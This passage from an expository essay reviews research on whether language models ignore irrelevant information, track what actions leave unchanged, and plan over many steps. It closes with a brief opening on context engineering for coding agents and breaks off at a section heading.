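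*Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* (Ransom, 2016) makes an older objection to this kind of theory. It argues that emotions may help people pick out what is relevant within a context, but don't help them move from one context to another, because what an emotion should respond to also changes with the context. Fear makes a snake relevant on a hiking trail, but a visitor to a zoo can ignore the same snake behind glass. Values have the same difficulty. Thirst makes water relevant as something to drink, but if the house is on fire, water is relevant for putting the fire out.

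Heylighen answers that people have many values, which conflict until something like a discussion in the global workspace resolves the conflict. The objection to Shanahan and Baars applies here too. Thirst and fear explain why some messages are strong, but not how the brain gives each message the right strength in a new situation.

One could test whether an agent needs something at stake to learn what is relevant by training two copies of the same agent. Damage permanently reduces what one copy can do, while the other starts fresh after every accident. Both then enter a building where the color of the walls determines which doors will lock, a rule that no human text would have suggested. Having something to lose matters if only the vulnerable copy learns to watch the walls, but not if both learn it equally fast, at least for this kind of relevance. Heylighen might object that a robot with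 a damaged arm is still not alive, but he would then need to name something that living things can notice and such a robot can't.

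## Do language models ignore irrelevant information?

R2D1 failed because it had to work through every irrelevant implication in order to ignore it. A language model also reads everything in its context window, but quickly enough that the reading itself is no problem. What matters is whether the irrelevant parts change its answer. Researchers test this by taking a task that a model can already do and adding a *distractor*, which is information that has no bearing on the right answer. Here is a typical problem, slightly reworded:

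> Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. How old is Jessica now?

Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The sentence about the father is the distractor. (It implies that he was 14 when Claire was born, but that doesn't matter here either.)

### Soap for a year

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues took 100 school arithmetic problems and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. Some sentences fitted the topic of the problem, while others were about something else, such as a person's shoe size. The researchers checked by hand that none of them changed the answer. They then tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and a version of GPT-3.5, on 4,000 problems from the collection, which they called GSM-IC.

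Codex, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added irrelevant sentence. It got every version right for only six of the 100 problems.

In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence is about a neighbor who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With it, three ways of prompting led to wrong answers of $96, $192 and $960. The $960 came from using the neighbor's 10 months for Maria's soap. The $96 came from charging Maria for a bar every month, so an irrelevant sentence can cause an error even when its number isn't used in the calculation.

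Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they matched the problem's topic. Codex solved 63.1% of the problems with an on-topic sentence added and 80.7% with an off-topic one. Telling it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its overall score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly every problem, but not on every attempt. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

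Later models have largely overcome this weakness. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, kept high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. GSM-IC had been public for two years by then, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar problems. But such training can teach a more general skill. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with strong distractors, and the models also improved on problems unlike those they had trained on.

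### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on math problems with added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. Such clauses are harder to dismiss than a sentence about a neighbor's shampoo. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

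All the models in the study did much worse on problems like this one:

| Model | Correct without the clause | Correct with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The models' scores generally didn't recover even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

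Some of the problems are too unclear to support that conclusion. In one, the solver must use the prices of bread and muffins to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions it. Textbook problems rarely include unnecessary facts, so using every fact is often sensible. But this doesn't excuse every mistake. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies for $291 at today's prices, and the question includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid a year earlier.

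These scores date from October 2024. The best model tested, o1-preview, is now several generations old, so the scores don't show how a current model would do.

### The opera house in Dresden

A different kind of test hides one useful sentence in a long text. In older versions, the question often shared words with the hidden sentence, so a model could find the sentence by matching words. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", which removes this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must already know that the opera house is in Dresden.

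Small language models are bad at ignoring irrelevant information, especially in long texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on NoLiMa, where the question shares almost no words with the sentence needed to answer it. The open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000. The newer but smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task without the limit on shared words, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. Using the question to adjust how Qwen2.5-7B handles position raised its NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, so the unmodified model had been missing sentences that it was able to use.

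*UNREAL* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can contain a match without fully using it. The study split NoLiMa texts into chunks, averaged each chunk's attention keys over its tokens, and compared the result with the averaged queries of the question. This picked out the right chunk more often than chance, although the model, Nemotron-3-Nano, was not trained to do this. When the study added distractors, chunks that a search system had retrieved as possible answers lowered the score more than the same number of random chunks, and the gap grew with the number of chunks.

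### Length or competition?

A long text may hurt a model's performance because the model handles length badly whatever the text contains, or because some passages draw its attention away from the one that matters. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by masking the added text so that the model couldn't attend to it. Llama-3.1-8B's scores still fell by 15.5 to 21.1 percentage points with 7,500 or more masked tokens.

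*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces the effect but gives a different explanation. Masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the tokens that the model can see, and models don't encounter such gaps in training. In a test of finding information among 32,000 tokens, masking the filler cost 46 points of accuracy, while leaving the same filler visible cost nothing. The study also added 4,096 tokens to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and gave them to the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B:

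| Added to the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space, visible | 36.0% |

Masked text, which the model couldn't see, hurt performance more than visible text did. This is strong evidence that masking doesn't test length alone. But blank space hurt performance the most, so length can sometimes hurt too. The comparison with visible text on MMLU stops at 4,096 tokens and doesn't explain the larger losses beyond that.

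One can also start with a long text and shorten it. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, points out that researchers often do this by cutting out the middle, which may remove the facts that the model needs. One of the tests in the study, BABILong, scatters simple facts about who went where, and with which object, among passages from books. When Arjmandi kept only a quarter of each text by cutting the middle, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%. The result was quite different when Arjmandi kept all the facts and cut only the passages from books:

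| Model | Full text | A quarter of the text, with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

Removing the irrelevant text clearly helped the two weaker models. It changed the results of the two stronger ones, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, no more than chance would, so this kind of filler was no longer a noticeable problem for them, at least in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant text can also make results worse. In a test of finding one reply in a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 did worse after Arjmandi removed the parts it didn't need.

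Passages from old novels look nothing like facts about Mary and a football, so they distract a model only a little. *MUDDLE* (2026) compares random documents with documents on the same topic as the question, keeping the length equal. The random documents hardly affected gpt-5-mini's score, and the documents on the same topic lowered it only slightly.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found much larger effects on models from 2025. They added distractors to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat, and 48.0 with text that another model had written to look relevant to the question. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, but the ordinary average still falls from 80.2 to 57.0.

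The look-alike text hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. Gemini's score on a mathematics competition fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, while its score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can safely ignore any added text. When the answer has to come from documents, the model must decide which ones to rely on, so a convincing fake acts more like false evidence than noise.

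Lee and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness through training. With random documents added, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 35.7. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the average to 38.1, and training that also rewarded identifying the helpful information raised it to 55.5. So a model can learn to filter better, but it may need feedback on which information it used as well as on its answer.

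### Steady averages and changing answers

Irrelevant text can change a model's answers without changing its average score. Suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong. If the text reverses this, the average is still 50%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting 10,000 tokens of words made of random letters before exam questions. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so the researchers ran each question 20 times without the words and 20 times with them, then subtracted the change expected from chance.

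These are the results for three models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without any written reasoning. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Change in the average score | Average change per question, up or down | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

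The meaningless words changed GPT-5.5's average score by at most 0.9 points on each of the study's four sets of questions, but the model still became noticeably worse at some questions and better at others. This weakness is smaller in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4. Both models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

These changes are hard to guard against because they occur on different questions in different models. On one of the exams, knowing which questions the words affected in one model did not help predict which they would affect in another. Even ten tokens of meaningless words had some effect. A series of other questions and answers from the same exam changed GPT-5.4's answers more, on average, than meaningless words did. This fits the results on competition, since old exam questions resemble the new one more than meaningless words do.

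*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines how irrelevant text gets into an answer. Its example is a sentence about computers placed before a question about Germany whose answer is "Berlin". The network can assign a lower probability to "Berlin" without losing its information about Germany, because information from the irrelevant sentence can be present alongside it in the vector from which the network predicts the answer. Even if the network gives the sentence no attention at that point, earlier layers may already have mixed some of its information into the vector. One short sentence can cause this problem, so it is separate from the dilution of attention in long texts.

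### An apple and an orange

Zhang and colleagues found that models often handle irrelevant sentences better when they have more time to reason. Even a little written reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier, and a lot nearly eliminated its new calculation mistakes. But going from medium to high reasoning effort didn't reduce the drop on the worst-affected questions, where GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

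In 2025, Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning made models worse, an effect they called *inverse scaling*. In the simplest task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, then given up to five distractors, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code. It is then asked how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with the code. Its written reasoning often went from the distractors to the simple answer and then back to the distractors. Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use all the information they had, which often helps but here distracted them from counting two pieces of fruit.

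OpenAI's o3 was more stable, although it also tended to write less. It had a different weakness, often treating a question as a hard problem when the distractors made it look like a famous paradox. It did better with more distractors, perhaps because the paradox was then harder to recognize.

For DeepSeek R1, the cause is less certain. With five mathematical distractors, its accuracy was about 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. That experiment didn't fix how long R1 reasoned, so confusion may have led to the longer answers rather than resulted from them. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning, R1 didn't show the same decline. Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both experiments, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

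Lee and colleagues also report that when distractors were present, models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Those trained to reason generally mentioned the distractors more often than the models they were built from, particularly when they answered incorrectly.

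These findings don't necessarily conflict with the benefits that Zhang and colleagues measured. Random letters offer nothing to reason about, so extra thought can go into the question. A probability puzzle or a plausible document gives the model something to reason about, and a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to use it. This is Hamlet's problem again, since a model that reasons for too long can lose an answer it already had. Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models than Gema and colleagues, who used models from 2025. Running the apple-and-orange task on current models would show whether newer models have learned when to stop reasoning or whether meaningless words are just easier to ignore.

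### Ten facts about a city

Only one of these studies takes the frame problem itself as its subject. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave models the role of a city guide and told them ten things about the city:

1. There is an old café on the street.
2. A small car has broken down and is standing in the street.
3. Children are playing in the square.
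4. The windows of a distant building have started flashing.
5. It is sunny, but there may be light rain in the afternoon.
6. A shopping mall is giving away ice cream.
7. An apartment building could collapse at any moment.
8. Ambulances keep coming and going at a large hospital.
9. Inspections are delaying the trains.
10. Mimosas are in bloom in a park.

A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. It then receives new information that there is construction on the way, the path near the café is closed, and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. These changes make the café and the train delays relevant, though they hardly mattered before.

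Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, which makes 13 conditions. Each had five attempts, and each attempt could earn up to 60 points. The averages were:

| Model | Score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi 3, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 |
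| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 |

The large commercial models clearly did better than the small open ones, several of which produced little or nothing usable. Oka concluded that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the frame problem.

The exact scores are less reliable. ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, though Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. Oka lists the lack of human graders as a limitation. Only one of the six grading criteria, worth ten points, was about selecting relevant information. On that criterion, the four commercial models averaged between 7.4 and 9.2, so much of the difference in their totals came from other qualities, such as the clarity of the explanation.

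There was also no answer key. The grader criticized ChatGPT-4o for being inconsistent about the flashing windows, but the prompt doesn't give enough information to tell whether they matter, since the flashing could be a reflection or a fire. "Route optimization" was worth ten points, but the prompt doesn't include a map, so no one could work out the best route.

The new information is a weak test of adapting to change. It was in the same prompt as everything else, so a model had read about the closed path before it began its answer and never had to abandon a plan it had already made. Oka also used only one scenario, so a high score could reflect familiarity with questions about city routes. A simple improvement would be to keep the ten facts but change the visitor's goal. For example, the mimosas and the rain would both matter to someone who wanted to photograph flowers.

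Even a better version would test only part of the relevance problem, because someone has already picked out ten facts from everything true of the city. R2D1's method of labeling each item as relevant or irrelevant is practical for ten items, though not for millions of implications. The arithmetic tests are similar, since each contains everything needed for the answer plus one or a few extra statements. The long-context tests supply far more text, but that text still includes the sentence the model needs. NoLiMa goes a little further, because the model has to supply the link between the opera house and Dresden from its own knowledge, but the question points directly to Dresden.

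A human guide might also wonder whether the library is open today. That could matter more than anything on Oka's list, but a model can sort the ten facts correctly without checking this. A test could give the model access to the library's opening hours without mentioning them, and set the visit on a holiday when the library is closed. A model that only filters the listed facts would still send the visitor there.

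## Do language models know what an action leaves unchanged?

The original frame problem fits into a short puzzle:

> The red box is in the kitchen, the blue box is in the hall, the green box is in the garage, and the white box is in the attic. Someone moves the red box to the hall, then the blue box to the garage, then the red box to the attic. Where is the red box? Where is the green box?

The red box is in the attic, and the green box is still in the garage. A program that works like STRIPS would keep one location for each box and overwrite it when the box moves:

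| | Red | Blue | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | kitchen | hall | garage | attic |
| After the first move | hall | hall | garage | attic |
| After the second move | hall | garage | garage | attic |
| After the third move | attic | garage | garage | attic |

The program holds only the latest row, so it can't give an old location by mistake. A language model has the whole story in its context window, including two outdated locations for the red box, and has to pick the current one. For the green box, it has to use the location in the first sentence and ignore the other boxes' moves.

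One advantage of keeping the whole story is that unchanged facts take no work until someone asks about them. If the green box was in the garage when the story last mentioned it, the model can answer "garage" without a frame axiom for each move. But suppose a coin is in the blue box. The coin is now in the garage too, but this isn't stated anywhere, so the model has to combine two facts, as with the spoon in the cup.

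### Looking back and working forward

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, attribute much of the transformer's success to this ability to look back. A transformer can often find an earlier statement instead of keeping track of a changing situation, which is harder. Older *recurrent* networks carried only a compact summary forward, so they had to select what to keep as each word arrived.

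Looking back at earlier text doesn't help when the text never states the answer. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3. The ball goes to position 2, then 3, then back to 1, and each step depends on the one before. In a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers. If the network works out the first swap in layer 5, it can use the result for the second swap only in layer 6 or above. A 60-layer network that handled one swap per layer could track at most 60 swaps.

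When the network reaches a conclusion in a high layer, its lower layers also can't use that conclusion to process the next words. Mozer and colleagues give a 2025 example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model assumed a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it answered that he very likely would. Researchers had found that in a smaller model, the lower layers mix the two meanings of "bank" and only the higher layers settle on the river. When the model then reads "ATM", its lower layers still have the mixture. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

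A model can get around the limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap. The text re-enters at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next swap. This takes time and fills the context window, and the model may still fail to use what it wrote. In another of Mozer and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 chose 42 in its written reasoning as the secret number for a guessing game. When the player guessed 42, Gemini answered "lower". The number should have stayed the same throughout the game, so this is a small failure of inertia, though a single conversation doesn't show how common such failures are.

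Mozer and colleagues would prefer networks that feed the results of their high layers back to low ones as they work through a text. But such networks have to process their training texts in order, so they lose the speed that made transformers practical.

### Shuffling five objects

Networks can also learn to use fewer layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the order after each one. Many other tracking problems can be converted into the five-object version of this task.

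Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. A network can therefore combine the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the two results, and so on. Each round doubles the number of rearrangements that a single result covers, so 100 rearrangements take seven rounds.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of this method in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the networks' vectors, and with each further layer the classifiers succeeded on sequences roughly twice as long. They also changed the first rearrangement, which changed the final answer, and then restored the original vectors for part of the sequence to see when the original answer came back. The results were consistent with the method of combining groups, and they found no evidence that the networks updated the order one step at a time.

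So in the middle layers, these networks have vectors for what a group of moves would do to any starting order, rather than anything like the table of boxes. The current order appears only when the groups extend back to the first move.

Some of the networks also used a shortcut. Each swap of two objects changes their order from even to odd or from odd to even, so a network can rule out half of the possible orders by checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Networks that used this shortcut generally did worse on long sequences. With or without the shortcut, accuracy was almost perfect up to about the length used in training and then dropped steeply. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

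### The sink, the cup and the stove

A simulator has to produce the whole next state, while the puzzle about boxes requires only one location at a time. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on this task using 31 text games about everyday science. For each step, GPT-4 received a list of all the objects and their properties, the rules of the game, and an action.

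In one game, the player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The direct effect is that the sink is on. The water then fills the cup, which is a change caused by the environment. The stove stays as it was. Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately, and asked GPT-4 either to write out the whole new state or to list only the differences. These are the results when GPT-4 had rules written by a language model:

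| What should happen | Correct, whole state | Correct, differences only |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes something | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| The action changes nothing | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| The environment changes something | 44.1% | 49.7% |
| The environment changes nothing | 61.9% | 93.8% |

When nothing should change, almost any mistake GPT-4 makes is changing something it should have left alone. It did much better when it only had to list what had changed, which is how STRIPS describes an action, so many of its mistakes about unchanged facts came from having to copy them all out.

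Changes caused by the environment were the hardest to predict. When GPT-4 had to predict them together with the direct effects of an action, it often missed them, even in cases it could get right separately. For example, it might predict that the sink turns on but not that the cup under the tap fills.

The "changes nothing" rows cover only steps in which every object stays the same. When the sink turns on, one score covers the sink, the cup and the stove together, so the table doesn't show how often GPT-4 got the sink right and the stove wrong. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Its best score on complete steps in which something changed was 59.9%, and at that rate it would get ten in a row right less than 1% of the time.

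### Direct effects, indirect effects and roads

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, come closer to comparing the different kinds of fact. They took eight standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods by truck, and asked questions about the state after 1, 10 or 19 actions. An answer set solver worked out the correct answers. They sorted the facts by type:

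- *Base* facts change directly through an action, such as whether a robot is carrying a ball.
- *Derived* facts depend on other facts. For example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and nobody is holding it.
- *Static* facts never change, such as which places are connected.

The scores below are for true-or-false questions, on which guessing gets about 50%. Handa and colleagues also trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on similar questions.

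| Model | Actions | Base | Derived | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 81.3% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 90.2% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 74.6% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19 | 76.2% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 1 | 96.3% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 19 | 83.6% | 76.5% | 96.9% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of four to seven points, so small differences mean little. But after 19 actions, derived facts were the hardest for GPT-4o and the trained model, and tied for hardest for Llama 3.1 70B. Static facts also became harder for Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because a long list of actions never mentions them. Once trained, the smaller model got nearly all the static questions right after 19 actions but still missed almost a quarter of those about derived facts.

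An action can also leave non-static facts unchanged. An untouched block keeps its position, for example, although this test counts position as something that actions can change. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) examines how an early version of ChatGPT handled such facts. As the number of steps grew, errors increased mainly in states that should have stayed unchanged.

On this evidence, language models make the most errors on indirect effects and the fewest on direct effects. Unchanged facts are easy for them over a few steps but become a serious source of error over many. All of the models tested are now old, and this ranking may be different for current ones.

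In a further test, Handa and colleagues added rules that made indirect effects harder to work out. A block is *stable* if it is clear and on the table. It can be painted if it is stable and the robot's hand is empty, and it is on display if it can be painted and has nothing on top. Suppose block 3 is on block 7, which is on block 6, and the hand picks up block 3. Block 7 becomes clear, but it isn't on the table, so it isn't stable. It therefore can't be painted and isn't on display.

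When the models had to list all the relevant facts, GPT-4o got none of the 38 questions right, and OpenAI's o1-preview got 7 (18.4%). The scoring was strict, since one missing fact could make a whole list wrong. But GPT-4o often left out the new properties altogether, even though the rules were in its prompt. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was relying on the familiar versions of these domains, which don't have the extra rules.

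### Rewriting the state after every action

If old information causes a model to make mistakes, one remedy is to make it work more like STRIPS. *ProRAC* does this in three stages. A language model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. It then receives the current state and one action at a time, checks that the action is possible, and writes out the complete new state. At the end, it answers the question from the final state alone. Each step is a separate call to the model with the domain's rules in the prompt, and *ProRAC* uses no logical solver.

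The study tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three benchmarks. On TRAC, which has sequences of at most five actions with blocks, all three models reached 100% on every task, up from between 73% and 98% when asked directly. The results on ActionReasoningBench and the third benchmark, ACPBench, were mixed. These examples show how far they went in each direction:

| Task | Model | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
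|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of actions, Mystery | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2% | 100% |
| Whether actions are possible, Satellite | GPT-4o | 75.7% | 94.6% |
| Complete state, Visitall | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Effects of actions, Grippers | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 59.6% |
| Checking a plan, Floortile (ACPBench) | DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 60% |

Some of the gains are possible without the full method, since two worked examples were enough to raise DeepSeek-V3's score on the Mystery task to 91.3%. The comparison also depends on corrected answers, because the researchers fixed the labeling errors they noticed in ActionReasoningBench.

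The loss on Visitall is the most interesting for the frame problem. In this domain, a robot visits places on a map, and the starting state lists every connection between them. The connections never change, but the model has to copy the whole list after each action. If there are 100 facts and 19 actions, and the model copies each fact correctly 99.9% of the time, it has only about a 15% chance of making all 1,900 copies without a mistake. Thielscher's complaint about proofs that carry each fact past every action applies here, except that copying errors don't arise in a proof. Asking the model to write only the changes, and letting an ordinary program update the list, would avoid these errors.

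The study sorted the typical mistakes of both ProRAC and ordinary prompting under three classical headings:

- **Frame problem.** An object changes although the action has nothing to do with it, or fails to change when it should.
- **Ramification problem.** The model puts a block on the table but doesn't notice that the block underneath it is now clear.
- **Qualification problem.** The model overlooks that an action's conditions are met, or invents extra conditions and concludes that a possible action is impossible.

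The first and third headings are broader than the original problems. Failing to change an object that the action affects is a mistake about an effect, not about what stays the same. These benchmarks give the model a complete list of conditions, whereas the original qualification problem arises because the list is endless. The study also gives no count of the mistakes under each heading, so it can't establish which kind is most common.

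### Plans of several hundred steps

More recent evidence comes from planning. A plan works only if every action is possible when its turn comes, so an error about where one block is can make a 200-step plan fail. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks from eight domains, allowed no tools, and checked every plan with a program. A second version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings, so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge about trucks or blocks.

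| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. This is strong evidence that recent models can track what their actions leave unchanged, at least when they can reason in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the domains even with random names, for example by noticing that a puzzle had the structure of the game Sokoban. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names.

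Two features of the test make the tracking easier. The tasks are written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which lists what each action changes and treats everything else as unchanged. The model doesn't have to work out that driving a truck doesn't move the packages at the depot. The test also lets the model choose a plan that is easy to track. With blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table first and then built the new stacks, so it no longer had to track the old ones.

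The models still did badly in some domains. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A failed plan doesn't show whether the model lost track of a fact or just didn't find a good route to the goal, so we can't break these results down into errors about direct effects, indirect effects and unchanged facts.

PlanBench, which researchers once used to show that language models couldn't plan, is much easier. Its tasks with blocks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in each of four PlanBench tasks. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49% by itself, but 90% to 100% when language models translated the problem into PDDL and a classical planner solved it. In that setup, the classical planner tracks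 what changes.

GPT-5.4's low scores may be partly due to the settings or the grading, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four tasks without help. GPT-5-mini also did the grading, and when it graded the same PlanBench answers again, the scores varied by up to ten points.

### A file that isn't there

Researchers have been training language models specifically to simulate the environments agents work in. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and computer terminals. The model receives the history and the agent's next action, and predicts what the agent will see.

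An agent may not see everything that changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative message. If the terminal prints nothing, a model that predicts an empty response is right, even if it later treats the file as still there.

A better test would be to issue 20 more commands, then ask the model to list the files and run a program that needs the deleted one. If the deleted file is back on the list, the model has lost track of a direct effect. If a different file has disappeared, it has lost track of an unchanged fact. If the program runs normally, it has missed an indirect effect. Repeating the test on current models with increasing gaps would show which kind of fact they lose first.

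## How do AI agents find relevant information in a changing environment?

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix an online shop that charges customers in Norway the wrong delivery fee. The mistake is in a single line, but the shop's code and documents fill 4,000 files, too much for the agent's context window, so it has to choose what to read. If the work takes hours, the agent also has to choose what to keep in its context window, and other people may be editing the same files in the meantime.

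Chase, in *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*, notes that developers seem to be converging on one design for agents. A language model runs in a loop and calls tools inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can run code safely. The program around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the text the model reads at each step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) calls choosing that text *context engineering*. This choice can make a large difference. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, cites a test in which the same model solved 17 of 25 tasks in the weakest of eight harnesses and 22 in the strongest, though with so few tasks some of the gap may be luck.

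Larger context windows have not removed the need to select what information a model receives. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that when context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, the advice was to put everything in and let the model work out what was relevant. But a long context can override what a model already knew, irrelevant facts can influence its answer, and new information can contradict old. A mistake can also get into the context and stay there, which Breunig calls *context poisoning*. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard in the 1996 game *Pokémon Red*. The guard needs tea in the 2004 remake, but lemonade in the original. By October 2026, Breunig was describing context engineering as knowing when to be "deterministic" and when to be "probabilistic", or roughly, which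 choices to fix in ordinary code and which to leave to the model.

### One line in 4,000 files

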